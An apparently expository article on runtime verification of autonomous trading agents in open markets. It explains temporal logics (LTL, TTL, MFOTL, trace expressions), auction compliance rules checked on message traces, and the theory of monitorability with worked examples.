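# Checking Autonomous Agents in Open Markets from Their Messages with Temporal Logic

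## Open markets, message traces and temporal logic

Runtime verification means checking whether an observed execution of a system satisfies a formally stated rule. In a market of autonomous agents, programs that offer goods, bid for them and pay on their owners' behalf, the execution consists of the messages the agents send one another. A typical rule is that the seller awards an item only after someone has bid for it. Writing such a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, produces a formula that a program can evaluate.

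The method matters most in open markets, where agents with different owners may join and leave, and where the operator and participants cannot inspect one another's internals, such as code, to find out whether an agent will follow the rules. Messages are therefore nearly the only evidence they have.

### Why outsiders have only the messages

Separate owners have good reasons to keep their code private. A buyer's program contains the highest price its owner would pay, and a seller who could read that number would have little reason to accept less. Even if owners published their code, the operator would still have to trust that the published program is the one sending the bids.

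A market operator could in principle inspect every agent before the market opens, but would miss any agent that joins later. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, argues that verification before deployment is insufficient for systems that agents of different kinds can freely join or leave, and also for agents that learn, because nobody can fully predict which events such an agent will meet. She proposes that agents check themselves, but this requires the cooperation of each owner, which a market operator cannot count on.

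### Model checking and runtime verification

Model checking is the classical way to verify a system automatically. A model checker takes a model of the system and a formula, and determines whether every possible execution of the model satisfies the formula. If an execution does not, the checker outputs it as a counterexample. The result is strong because it covers situations that have never occurred, but it requires a model. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, distinguishes white-box systems, whose model accurately reflects the implementation; gray-box systems, whose model leaves things out; and black-box systems, which have no reliable model and which an outsider knows only through their executions. Somebody else's trading agent is a black box. Hoogendoorn and Gini, in *Automated Analysis of Auction Traces*, rejected model checking for auctions for this reason.

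Publishing every agent's code would not, in general, make an open market checkable in advance. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) studies systems in which agents with a fully known program may join and leave at any moment, and gives auctions as an example. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and every specification in its logic, whether the system meets the specification. The proof uses the agents to simulate a counter machine, with agents storing the counter values and a counter going down when an agent leaves. The paper also identifies a restricted class of open systems for which a decision procedure exists, so some open markets might be checkable in advance, but only if the agents' code is published.

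Runtime verification checks the executions that occurred rather than all possible executions. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes the difference in terms of the set of message sequences that satisfy a formula φ. Model checking has to establish that this set contains every sequence the system could produce, while runtime verification has to establish only that it contains one recorded sequence w. Runtime verification is therefore often computationally easier, and it requires no knowledge of what produced w.

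Checking an agent's messages can miss behaviour that its program allows. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) makes the general point that runtime verification explores only a portion of a system's possible behaviour and therefore gives weaker guarantees. Suppose a seller's program cheats only when a single buyer turns up. A model checker with access to the program would find that branch. A check of the messages would correctly clear the seller in every auction with two buyers, because the seller did nothing wrong in those auctions.

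### What "non-intrusive" rules out

A check is non-intrusive if it reads messages without altering, delaying or blocking them and without accessing the agents' internals. Such a check cannot add logging code to a bidder's program or stop a forbidden bid before it reaches the seller.

A non-intrusive check also must not make the market wait. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) arranges monitoring methods on a spectrum from completely asynchronous to completely synchronous. In a synchronous set-up, the system pauses after an event until the check of that event has finished. Even if the check finds no fault, the pause can push a bid past the deadline and change who wins. A non-intrusive check therefore belongs at the asynchronous end, where it works on copies of the messages, for example from the log of the platform that relays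 them.

The same formulas can serve both styles. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a rule language based on temporal logic for large language model agents that call software tools. The framework scores a finished record in offline mode, while in online mode it examines each proposed tool call before execution and may block it. Only the offline mode is non-intrusive in the sense above. Researchers use the terms differently. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, notes that some take "monitoring" to imply interaction with the system and regard "verification" as passive. Leucker and Schallhart do not use "monitor" to imply interaction, and neither does the definition below.

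### From messages to a trace

The running example is a small auction. Seller A offers one item. Buyers B and C each send a sealed bid, so neither sees the other's price. A awards the item to the higher bidder, who then pays the winning bid. The agents and the two prices follow an example by Hoogendoorn and Gini.

| Position | Time | Type | Sender | Receiver | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | offer | A | B and C | item 1 |
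| 2 | 10:04 | bid | B | A | item 1, price 5 |
| 3 | 10:05 | bid | C | A | item 1, price 6 |
| 4 | 10:08 | award | A | C | item 1 |
| 5 | 10:10 | payment | C | A | item 1, price 6 |

Each row records one observed message as an event with a type, sender, receiver, data and time. Existing tools use much the same format. *RV4JaCa* (2022), which adds runtime verification to the agent-programming platform JaCaMo, matches messages by sender, receiver, content and "performative", meaning the kind of speech act, such as a question or an assertion. *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (2025) divides messages more finely, treating sending and receipt as separate events. This distinction matters when a bid leaves the buyer before the deadline and reaches the seller after it.

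The whole table is a trace, the time-ordered record of the events a particular observer saw during a run. A run is one complete execution of an interaction, such as one auction from offer to payment. (Leucker and Schallhart allow runs to be infinite and call their finite prefixes "executions", but auctions end, so the distinction isn't needed here.) If the observer misses a message, the trace is shorter but the run is the same.

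Formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false of a single event. The proposition "bid" is true of rows 2 and 3, while "bid(C)", meaning a bid that C sent, is true of row 3 only. Several propositions can be true of one event, so Bollig treats an event as the set of propositions that hold at one step. Translating messages into propositions is trivial when they have a fixed format like the one above, but harder when they are ordinary prose. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes one attempt, a system called TemporalGuard that treats a conversation with a language model as a trace, turns its messages into atomic propositions and checks rules about the past on the result.

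A monitor is a program that reads a trace and outputs a verdict on whether a given formula holds on it. The verdict is true, false or, while the run continues, possibly undecided. A monitor can read events as they arrive or read a stored log afterwards. Nobody has to program it by hand for each rule, because every formula of the logic described next, when read on finite traces, translates into a finite automaton, as Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025) recall in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that takes in one event at a time.

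### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli and originally described infinite traces. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi published the version for finite traces in 2013, and *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) presents both. The two versions use the same formulas, which combine atomic propositions with the connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then") and with operators that refer to other positions in the trace. The table gives the meaning of five operators at position i of a trace with n events. The first four follow the finite-trace definitions of Barbaro and colleagues. The fifth refers to the past, and Aiba, Waga and colleagues derive it from a more general operator, "since", in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025).

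| Operator | Holds at position i if | Market sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds at every position from i to n | The seller never bids. | G ¬bid(A) |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at some position from i to n | After every award comes a payment. | G(award → F payment) |
| X φ (next) | i < n and φ holds at i + 1 | The message right after an award is a payment. | G(award → X payment) |
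| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some position j from i to n, and φ holds at every position from i up to j − 1 | The seller makes no award until someone has bid. | ¬award U bid |
| O φ (once) | φ holds at some position from 1 to i | Every award comes after some bid. | G(award → O bid) |

A formula holds on a trace if it holds at position 1. All five formulas in the table hold on the example auction.

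Some of the formulas demand more than their sentences suggest, and others less. "Next" refers to the next message in the log, regardless of how much time passes. If the platform keeps one log for two simultaneous auctions, a bid from the other auction may appear between C's award and C's payment, which makes the X formula false even though everybody behaved properly. "Until" also requires ψ to occur. If A makes an offer and nobody bids, the formula ¬award U bid is false because there is no bid, while G(award → O bid) is true because there is no award. The second formula is the better choice for a rule about sellers.

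The F formula is too lenient. Aiba and colleagues point out that a rule of the form G(request → F response) accepts two requests followed by a single response. In the market, A could award two items to C, C could pay once, and G(award → F payment) would still hold. One solution is to write a separate formula for each item. If the messages carry no identifier that pairs a payment with its award, the monitor has to count the unpaid awards, and Aiba and colleagues show that LTL cannot express such counting rules.

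### One formula, evaluated by hand

An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Evaluating G(award → O bid) on the five events of the example therefore takes one column for award, one for O bid, and a third that combines them.

| Position | Event | award | O bid | award → O bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | offer | false | false | true |
| 2 | bid by B | false | true | true |
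| 3 | bid by C | false | true | true |
| 4 | award to C | true | true | true |
| 5 | payment by C | false | true | true |

The last column is true at every position, so the formula with G in front holds at position 1, and the verdict is true.

If the award instead comes before both bids, the order is offer, award, bid, bid, payment. At position 2, "award" is true and "O bid" is false, so the implication is false, and so is the whole formula. No later message can make the formula true. A monitor for this rule needs only one bit of memory, which records whether any bid has occurred. If an award arrives while the bit is unset, the monitor outputs false.

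A second change to the trace deletes C's bid, leaving the offer, B's bid, the award to C and C's payment. The seller has now given the item to a buyer who never bid, which the rule was surely meant to prevent. Yet G(award → O bid) is true on this trace, because B's bid satisfies "O bid". G(award(C) → O bid(C)) detects the violation, and the same formula with B in place of C covers awards to B. A monitor cannot make up for a formula that is weaker than its author intended, and the stronger formulas can be checked only if the log records who sent each bid and who received the award.

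### Three questions for every check

Three questions come up in every check of this sort, whatever the market and the rule.

A finite trace can settle some rules but not others. An award before any bid makes G(award → O bid) permanently false. If the log ends right after the award to C, however, G(award → F payment) has been neither kept nor broken, since C may still pay. Elkoussy and Perez postpone checking rules of this kind until the run has ended.

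To check a rule, an observer needs to see the messages that the rule mentions. Buyer B sees the offer, its own bid and perhaps the award. Because the bids are sealed, B cannot tell whether C ever sent one, so B cannot check the stronger formula above, and a better logic would not help. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study that ran temporal rules over recorded attacks on language-model agents, concludes that the value of the check depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

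Hoogendoorn and Gini state that their method cannot guarantee compliance in future auctions. Results are even less certain to carry over to later runs when agents are built on language models, because the same input can produce different messages. Elkoussy and Perez illustrate this with two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code. The prompts and answers are identical, but in one run the agent searches the files first and in the other it looks nothing up. Only the first run satisfies a rule that requires the search.

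## Auction rules written as formulas and checked on a trace

An LTL formula can require that a bid come before an award, but not that the award go to the highest bid, because its atomic propositions carry no prices to compare. Hoogendoorn and Gini wrote their auction rules in a more expressive language, the Temporal Trace Language (TTL), and checked them with the TTL Checker. The study is small, but a reader can redo its example checks by hand and see which rules are missing.

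### Naming the time points

In LTL, "eventually" refers to some later position without naming it. TTL uses variables for time points and compares them with < and >, like numbers. A TTL trace γ is a function that assigns a state to every time point, and a state fixes which basic statements are true at that moment. The expression

state(γ, t) ⊨ bid(C, item 1, 6)

means that in trace γ, at time t, the statement "C bids 6 for item 1" is true. A logged message thus becomes a statement that is true at the time of the message.

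Formulas combine such expressions with the usual connectives and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"), whose variables range over agents, items, prices, time points and traces. The LTL rule G(award → O bid) becomes "for every t with an award there is a t′ ≤ t with a bid". With a variable for the buyer, the same formula can also require that the bid came from the winner, whoever that is. LTL needs a separate formula for each buyer, so nobody can write the rule for buyers who have yet to join.

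### Four rules for a first-price auction

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The seller's offer states three times: when bidding opens, the deadline for bids, and when the seller starts to consider them. Hoogendoorn and Gini give four rules, which they label P1 to P4. With shortened names, the rule against early bids looks like this in TTL:

∀γ ∀t, e, s, i [ state(γ, t) ⊨ offer(s, i) ∧ state(γ, t) ⊨ opens(i, e) ⇒ ¬∃t′ < e ∃b, p state(γ, t′) ⊨ bid(b, i, p) ]

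The formula means that if seller s offers item i at time t and states that bidding opens at e, then no buyer b bids any price p for that item before e. The table abbreviates "state(γ, t) ⊨ x" to "x @ t" and omits the outer "for all".

| Rule | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| No early bid (P1) | Nobody bids before bidding opens. | offer(s, i) @ t ∧ opens(i, e) @ t ⇒ ¬∃t′ < e ∃b, p: bid(b, i, p) @ t′ |
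| No early award (P2) | The seller awards nothing before the time for considering bids. | offer(s, i) @ t ∧ considers(i, e) @ t ⇒ ¬∃t′ < e ∃b: award(s, b, i) @ t′ |
| Payment (P3) | The winner later pays the price it bid. | offer(s, i) @ t₁ ∧ bid(b, i, p) @ t₂ ∧ award(s, b, i) @ t₃ ⇒ ∃t′ > t₃: payment(b, s, i, p) @ t′ |
| Highest bid wins (P4) | Before the award, nobody bid more than the winner. | offer(s, i) @ t₁ ∧ bid(b, i, p) @ t₂ ∧ award(s, b, i) @ t₃ ⇒ ¬∃t′ < t₃ ∃c, q: bid(c, i, q) @ t′ ∧ q > p |

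The payment rule sets no time limit.

### The two example traces

Both of the paper's example traces have one seller, A, and two buyers, B and C. In both, bidding opens at time 4, the deadline is 5, and A considers bids from time 8.

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B's bid | 5, sent before time 4 | 5, sent between times 3 and 4 |
| C's bid | 6 | 7 |
| Award | to C | to C |
| C's payment | 6 | 5 |
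| No early bid | **false** | **false** |
| No early award | true | true |
| Payment | true | **false** |
| Highest bid wins | true | true |

In the first trace, the rule against early bids fails because B bids at a moment t′ < 4. The values that make the formula false, b = B and p = 5, also identify the offender. The payment rule holds because the only award went to C, who then paid 6, as the formula requires. The rule on the highest bid holds because the only other price, 5, is lower than 6.

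In the second trace, C bid 7, so the payment rule requires a payment of 7. C paid 5, the amount of B's bid, so the formula is false. The trace contains no invoice, so we cannot tell whether C underpaid or A asked for too little. C's payment would have been correct in a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so the checker can evaluate a payment only if the auction type is specified.

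### Rules missing from the list

Both offers state a deadline, and none of the four formulas refers to it. Suppose B bids 5 at time 4, C bids 6 at time 7, A awards the item to C at time 8, and C pays 6. All four formulas are true, although the winning bid came two time units late. TTL could easily have caught this. Hoogendoorn and Gini even name a bid before a deadline as an example of what the language can express, and they present their four rules as a selection. The missing formula is

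offer(s, i) @ t ∧ deadline(i, d) @ t ⇒ ¬∃t′ > d ∃b, p: bid(b, i, p) @ t′

The formula uses >, so a bid at exactly time 5 is on time, whereas ≥ would make it late. The market's terms have to specify which is correct.

Rules with deadlines also have to specify which clock to use. Ganguly, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols*, monitor trades that span several blockchains, whose clocks may disagree by less than a known bound. If time runs in whole units and the bound is 2, a bid stamped 5 may have been made at 4, 5 or 6. If the deadline is 5, the bid is on time in the first two cases and late in the third. Their method therefore returns a set of verdicts, which can contain both true and false. They advise designers to avoid time limits of about the same size as the clock error. A platform can avoid the disagreement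 by stamping every message with its own clock, but the stamps then show when messages were received rather than when they were sent.

Adding the deadline formula exposes a fault in the rule on the highest bid, which counts every bid before the award, including invalid ones. Suppose B's early bid in the first trace had been 9 and A had rightly ignored it. The formula would be false, because somebody bid more than C's 6, and A would stand accused of choosing the wrong winner. The repair is to count only bids that arrived while bidding was open:

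offer(s, i) @ t₁ ∧ opens(i, e) @ t₁ ∧ deadline(i, d) @ t₁ ∧ bid(b, i, p) @ t₂ ∧ award(s, b, i) @ t₃ ⇒ ¬∃t′ ∃c, q: e ≤ t′ ≤ d ∧ bid(c, i, q) @ t′ ∧ q > p

Buyers who bid twice also cause false alarms. If C bids 5, raises to 6, wins and pays 6, the payment rule covers every bid C sent, so it also requires a payment of 5. The rule on the highest bid is false because it compares C's 5 with C's own 6. The four formulas work only if each buyer bids once, and no formula in the list checks that.

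The opposite error occurs when A awards the item to a buyer who never bid. The payment rule and the rule on the highest bid both begin with "if the winner bid p", so with no such bid they are true and the award passes. Adding the rule that the winner must have bid closes this gap:

award(s, b, i) @ t ⇒ ∃t′ < t ∃p: bid(b, i, p) @ t′

A market operator who relies on such a list would benefit from first testing it on invented traces, some with known violations and some that are unusual but legal.

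### When the check has to search for a better outcome

Hoogendoorn and Gini's second example is a reverse combinatorial auction, of the kind used in the task-allocation system MAGNET. The auctioneer is now the buyer and asks for quotes on several tasks. Suppliers bid on one task or on a bundle, and the cheapest valid set of bids should win. The rules against early bids and early awards stay almost the same. The rule on the winner becomes much longer, so Hoogendoorn and Gini build it from smaller definitions.

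A bid is valid if its times fit the windows in the request. A set of bids is valid if each bid in it is valid, the set covers every task exactly once, and the tasks can run in the required order. The formula for the order requires each task to start no sooner than the preceding task's latest start plus its duration. The award is correct if the awarded set is valid and no other valid set costs less.

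In the example trace, task 1 must start between times 10 and 12 and end by 15. Task 2 must start between 14 and 16, end by 18, and come after task 1.

| Bid | Price | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | start 10–12, duration 3 | start 15–16, duration 2 |
| 2 | 3 | start 10–12, duration 3 | not included |
| 3 | 3 | not included | start 14–15, duration 2 |

The buyer awards bids 2 and 3 for a total of 6. Each bid fits its time window, but together they break the required order, because task 1 may last until 12 + 3 = 15 while task 2 may start at 14. The rule is therefore false. Bid 1, at 7, keeps the order because its second task starts at 15 at the earliest. No other combination covers both tasks exactly once, so the buyer should have awarded bid 1.

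In the single-item auction, a program can check the winner by remembering the highest valid bid. In a combinatorial auction, it has to consider sets of bids, and n bids form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, which is 7 for three bids, 31 for five, and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Hoogendoorn and Gini cite known results that no efficient general algorithm can find the best set, or even approximate it. Such results assume P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method for finding them. Proving that an award is wrong can be much easier than confirming that it is right, because a losing supplier who knows the bids only has to point to one cheaper valid set, which anyone can check quickly.

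### What the checks cost

To measure running times, Hoogendoorn and Gini generated 50 artificial traces for each setting. They tested the simple auction with seven different numbers of bidders, from 1 to 90, and the bidders drew their prices at random. In the combinatorial auction, one supplier always bid on all tasks so that at least one set of bids covered every task, and the other suppliers included each task with probability 0.5. The number of tasks went up to six for the two timing rules and up to five for the rules that took more computation to check.

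| Auction | Rules | Bidders | Reported growth | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single item | no early bid, no early award | up to 90 | linear | a few milliseconds at most |
| Single item | payment, highest bid wins | up to 90 | exponential | several milliseconds |
| Combinatorial | no early bid, no early award | up to 50 | linear | about 0.1 milliseconds |
| Combinatorial | cheapest valid set, and a fourth rule that the paper times but does not print | up to 5 | exponential | up to hundreds of seconds |

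The number of tasks had no visible effect. Nearly all the cost came from the number of bidders.

"Exponential" seems too strong for the single-item auction. Hoogendoorn and Gini attribute the growth to the number of quantified variables, but that number is fixed for each formula. The number of steps needed to try every combination of values in the trace is therefore bounded by a fixed power of the trace's length, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. In the combinatorial auction the growth is exponential, because a variable ranges over sets of bids. Even so, five bids form only 31 sets, and a program written for this one task would check them almost instantly. The hundreds of seconds probably reflect how a general-purpose checker handles deeply nested quantifiers. Hoogendoorn and Gini suggest splitting traces into parts and checking these in parallel, which they had not yet tried.

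The generated single-item traces satisfied every rule. This suits a timing test because a checker can stop at the first violation but must read a trace without violations to the end. The experiment therefore measured only speed, not how often real sellers and buyers break the rules or how many violations the four formulas would miss. The authors left tests on real auction data to future work.

### Which language can state which rule

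Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) and trace expressions are alternatives to LTL and TTL for this work. MFOTL keeps the LTL operators and adds data, quantifiers and time limits. Trace expressions describe the permitted message sequences directly, building them from shorter sequences. For each pair of languages, the table gives a market rule that can be written in only one of the two. These comparisons assume no fixed limit on the number of possible buyers, prices or times. If there were only three buyers and four possible prices, an LTL formula could list every case.

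| Pair | Market rule | Language that can state it |
|---|---|---|
| LTL, MFOTL | The winner pays its own bid within three days. | MFOTL |
| LTL, TTL | No bid comes after the deadline that the seller chose for this offer. | TTL |
| LTL, trace expressions | There are as many payments as awards, though no message names an item. | trace expressions |
| MFOTL, TTL | No valid set of bids is cheaper than the awarded set. | TTL |
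| MFOTL, trace expressions | No buyer spends more than 10,000 in any thirty days. | MFOTL |
| TTL, trace expressions | The item goes to the highest bidder. | TTL |

*On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) restates Kamp's 1968 theorem that linear temporal logic (LTL) can express exactly what first-order logic can express with statements about single positions and their order. LTL therefore cannot express elapsed time or compare the data of two events.

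A formula can still express a deadline if the closing of the auction is itself an event. *Smart Contract Synthesis Modulo Hyperproperties* (2022) contains such a rule for a blind auction with two named bidders, which in the notation used here is G(close → X G ¬(bid(A) ∨ bid(B))). On finite traces, X ("next") requires a further message, so this formula is false whenever the closing message is the last one in the log. G(bid → ¬O close) avoids this problem and covers any number of bidders.

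**MFOTL.** Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe a monitor for this logic. Its events have a name and data, and its operators have time intervals, so that F[0,3] means "within three time units". If the unit is one day, the rule on prompt payment becomes

G ∀s, b, i, p: (award(s, b, i) ∧ O bid(b, i, p)) → F[0,3] payment(b, s, i, p)

MonPoly outputs the values that break the rule, with the time of the violation. One example in the paper limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 within thirty days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so MonPoly reports her with a total of $12,000 on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. His total is $11,000, but there is no violation because the withdrawals are forty days apart. A cap on a buyer's spending has the same form, as does a limit on a rate over a rolling window.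 *SoK* points out that past-time LTL cannot express such a rate limit because it has no numerical aggregation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, which studies recorded attacks on language-model agents, also uses MFOTL.

MonPoly accepts "eventually" only with an upper time limit, so it would reject the payment rule P3 as Hoogendoorn and Gini wrote it. The intervals are also fixed numbers in the formula, so when sellers choose their own deadlines, MonPoly can check them only if every event also carries its time as data.

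These restrictions help make large logs manageable. In a case study with Google, Basin and colleagues checked policies on more than 26 billion events logged over two years by cutting the log into slices and running MonPoly on each. In the worst case, memory use can still grow as a power of the length of the log so far.

MonPoly evaluates a formula step by step on finite tables, much as a database answers a query. For any one formula, the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the log. No polynomial-time method is known for finding the cheapest valid set of bids, and none exists if P ≠ NP, so a single formula of this kind cannot express the rule for choosing the winner of a combinatorial auction. TTL can express it because Hoogendoorn and Gini let a variable range over sets of bids, but this makes checking slower.

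Even recording a bundle as one event is awkward in plain MFOTL. *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types* (2023) notes that simple structures such as lists need complicated encodings, and adds a small programming language to the logic. The resulting monitor reads structured messages directly in JSON, a common data exchange format.

**Trace expressions.** Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2016), in *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification*, build sets of permitted traces with a handful of operators. The colon puts one event in front of a trace, ∨ offers a choice, ∧ requires two descriptions at once, and | interleaves two traces in any order. A definition may refer to itself, which makes counting possible. Their example of a stack, a store that must never give out more than somebody put in, adapts easily to awards and payments without item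 numbers:

U = ε ∨ award:(U | payment:ε)

Here ε is the empty trace. Either nothing happens, or an award occurs and one payment must follow, interleaved in any order with further events that obey the same rule. Each award adds one outstanding payment. The trace award, award, payment, payment satisfies the rule. A trace that starts with a payment fails at its first event. LTL cannot count unpaid awards because a formula's automaton has finitely many states and would need a separate one for every possible number of unpaid awards.

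Balanced sequences like these are context-free, which means the kind of grammar that describes nested brackets can generate them. Trace expressions can also describe sequences that no context-free grammar can generate. Ancona and colleagues give the example of n events of one type, followed by n of a second and n of a third. In a market, an auctioneer might send n invitations, receive n bids and then send n results. One expression matches invitations with bids, a second matches bids with results, and ∧ requires both. They also prove that every LTL formula has a trace expression that gives the same verdicts on finite observations, but some trace expressions have no equivalent LTL formula. When infinite traces are included, each language can express properties that the other can't. For example, a trace expression that allows any finite delay before a payment also allows the payment never to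 come, which LTL can rule out.

Plain trace expressions match each event to a type separately, so they cannot compare C's price with B's. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2017), in *Parametric Runtime Verification of Multiagent Systems*, add variables that take their values from messages as they arrive. They tested the extension on a version of the English auction. The auctioneer proposes a price to all bidders and waits for one reply from each. If at least two accept, the auctioneer raises the price by at least a fixed amount and starts another round. The number of bidders is not fixed until the auction starts.

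Checking time grew in proportion to the length of the trace times the number of bidders. The tool worked correctly with up to 500 bidders. With more, it reported violations that no agent had committed, because JADE, the platform that carried the messages, no longer delivered them in the order the agents sent them, and the monitor checked them in the order they arrived.

### Comparing prices while the auction is still running

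Rules that compare values at different moments are easy to check on a finished auction and can be impossible to check fully on a running one. Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, use an online auction to show this. They look for signs of shill bidding, in which a user bids only to drive up the price for the seller. One sign is a jump of at least 20% at a time when nobody has bid for a while. With p for the current price, b for the last bidder, t for the time left in the round, ε for some small number and a prime for the next value, the pattern for user u is

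F(b′ = u ∧ t ≤ ε ∧ p′ ≥ 1.2 · p)

On a complete log, the check does one multiplication for each pair of neighbouring entries. During the auction, a full answer also has to state whether later bids could still change the verdict. Felli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine this for every formula that compares values across time, because such formulas can describe the steps of a machine with two counters, whose behaviour no algorithm can predict in general. The problem is solvable if each comparison stays within a single moment, as in "the price is above 100". It is also solvable for some restricted comparisons across moments, and Felli and colleagues built a prototype monitor for these.

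## What an unfinished trace can and cannot decide

A monitor that reads an auction while it is still running needs the verdict "undecided" for rules that could still be kept or broken, such as the payment rule just after an award. A single message can settle some rules, but no message can ever settle certain others, and an operator should know which ones those are before relying on them.

### Good and bad prefixes

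Let u be the trace so far. Three-valued LTL, which Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, takes over from earlier work with Leucker and Schallhart, keeps the formulas of LTL and assigns verdicts as follows:

- true if every continuation of u satisfies the formula;
- false if no continuation of u satisfies it;
- undecided otherwise.

A finite trace u is a good prefix if every infinite continuation of it satisfies the formula, and a bad prefix if none does. Let L be the set of infinite traces that satisfy the formula, and let uΣ^ω be the set of infinite traces that begin with u. Then u is good if uΣ^ω ⊆ L and bad if uΣ^ω ∩ L = ∅. Continuations are infinite because the theory was developed for systems meant to run indefinitely. This suits a platform whose log keeps growing better than it suits a single auction, which ends.

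"Every continuation" includes absurd ones, such as a payment for an item that nobody has offered. The monitor has no information about the agents, so it cannot exclude any sequence of messages. Bollig proves that a true or false verdict never changes, whatever the agents do next. Each new message only removes possible continuations, so if all of them satisfied the formula before, the remaining ones still do.

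### Safety, co-safety and liveness

A formula expresses a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, and a co-safety property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. It expresses a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so any finite trace can still be extended to satisfy it. A formula is monitorable if every finite trace can be extended to a good or bad prefix. A finite trace that cannot be extended this way is called an ugly prefix, and after it the monitor outputs "undecided" forever.

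| Market rule | Formula | Safety | Co-safety | Liveness | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller never bids. | G ¬bid(A) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Somebody wins an item. | F award | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The second message is a bid. | X bid | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The seller never bids, and somebody wins an item. | G ¬bid(A) ∧ F award | no | no | no | yes |
| After every award comes a payment. | G(award → F payment) | no | no | yes | no |

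A monitor can find some safety properties permanently true before the trace ends. For example, if no award comes before the first bid, that bid makes G(award → O bid) permanently true, because "O bid" then holds at every later position. Safety rules are often described as rules that a monitor can only find broken, and Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) write in *Towards Partial Monitoring* that a monitor for a safety property outputs only "false" or "undecided". This is correct only for some safety properties, such as G ¬bid(A), which stays undecided until it is broken because the seller could always bid later.

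Many rules combine safety and liveness. Bauer restates a theorem by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, ¬award U bid is equivalent to G(award → O bid) ∧ F bid, and only the first conjunct can be violated during the auction.

### Building the monitor

Ferrando and Cardoso summarise the standard construction. It uses Büchi automata, which resemble finite automata but read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. For a formula φ, the construction has six steps:

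1. Write down φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton.
3. For every state, test whether the automaton would accept at least one infinite trace if it started there.
4. Turn each Büchi automaton into a finite automaton whose accepting states are the ones that passed this test. The automaton for φ now accepts u exactly when some continuation of u satisfies φ.
5. Make both automata deterministic.
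6. Run them side by side. If the automaton for ¬φ rejects u, no continuation can violate φ and the verdict is true. If the automaton for φ rejects u, the verdict is false. If both accept, the verdict is undecided.

They cannot both reject, since any continuation of u satisfies either φ or ¬φ.

Step 5 is necessary because a Büchi automaton may have more than one possible next state for the same message. For the formula F(award ∧ X payment), meaning that at some point a payment directly follows an award, the automaton can respond to each award by moving to a state that requires a payment next or by staying in its current state. A deterministic automaton avoids this choice by tracking all the states that the original could be in.

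The formula ¬award U bid is small enough to work through by hand. Assume that each message is an offer, a bid, an award or a payment. The automaton for φ starts in the state "waiting" and stays there on offers and payments. A bid takes it to the accepting state "done", which it never leaves. There is no transition from "waiting" for an award. Both states pass the test in step 3, since a bid leads from "waiting" to acceptance.

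The automaton for ¬φ also starts in "waiting", but this time that state is accepting, because a trace with neither a bid nor an award also violates φ. An award moves the automaton to the accepting state "broken", where it stays. "Waiting" has no transition for a bid. Both automata are already deterministic. Wherever a transition is missing, we add one to an extra rejecting state, "stuck".

| Message | Automaton for φ | Automaton for ¬φ | Verdict |
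|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | waiting | waiting | undecided |
| offer | waiting | waiting | undecided |
| bid by B | done | stuck | true |
| bid by C | done | stuck | true |
| award to C | done | stuck | true |
| payment by C | done | stuck | true |

If the award came directly after the offer, the pair of states would be "stuck" and "broken", and the verdict would be false. So the complete monitor has three states, one for each verdict.

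In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, because steps 2 and 5 each contribute one exponential. This construction happens once, before the monitor starts. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, tested an extended version of it on more than 100,000 random formulas and traces. The time to build a monitor grew exponentially with the length of the formula, but reading an event took about 0.001 milliseconds, however long the trace already was.

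### Why the payment rule never gets a verdict

G(award → F payment) is not monitorable because any finite trace u can be continued in a way that makes the formula true and in another that makes it false. If a payment follows u and then nothing but offers, every award has a later payment and the formula is true. If an award follows u and then nothing but offers, the last award remains unpaid and the formula is false. So u is neither a good nor a bad prefix, and since u could be any finite trace, the formula has no good or bad prefixes. The construction above therefore produces a monitor that outputs "undecided" on every trace, however long C has owed the money.

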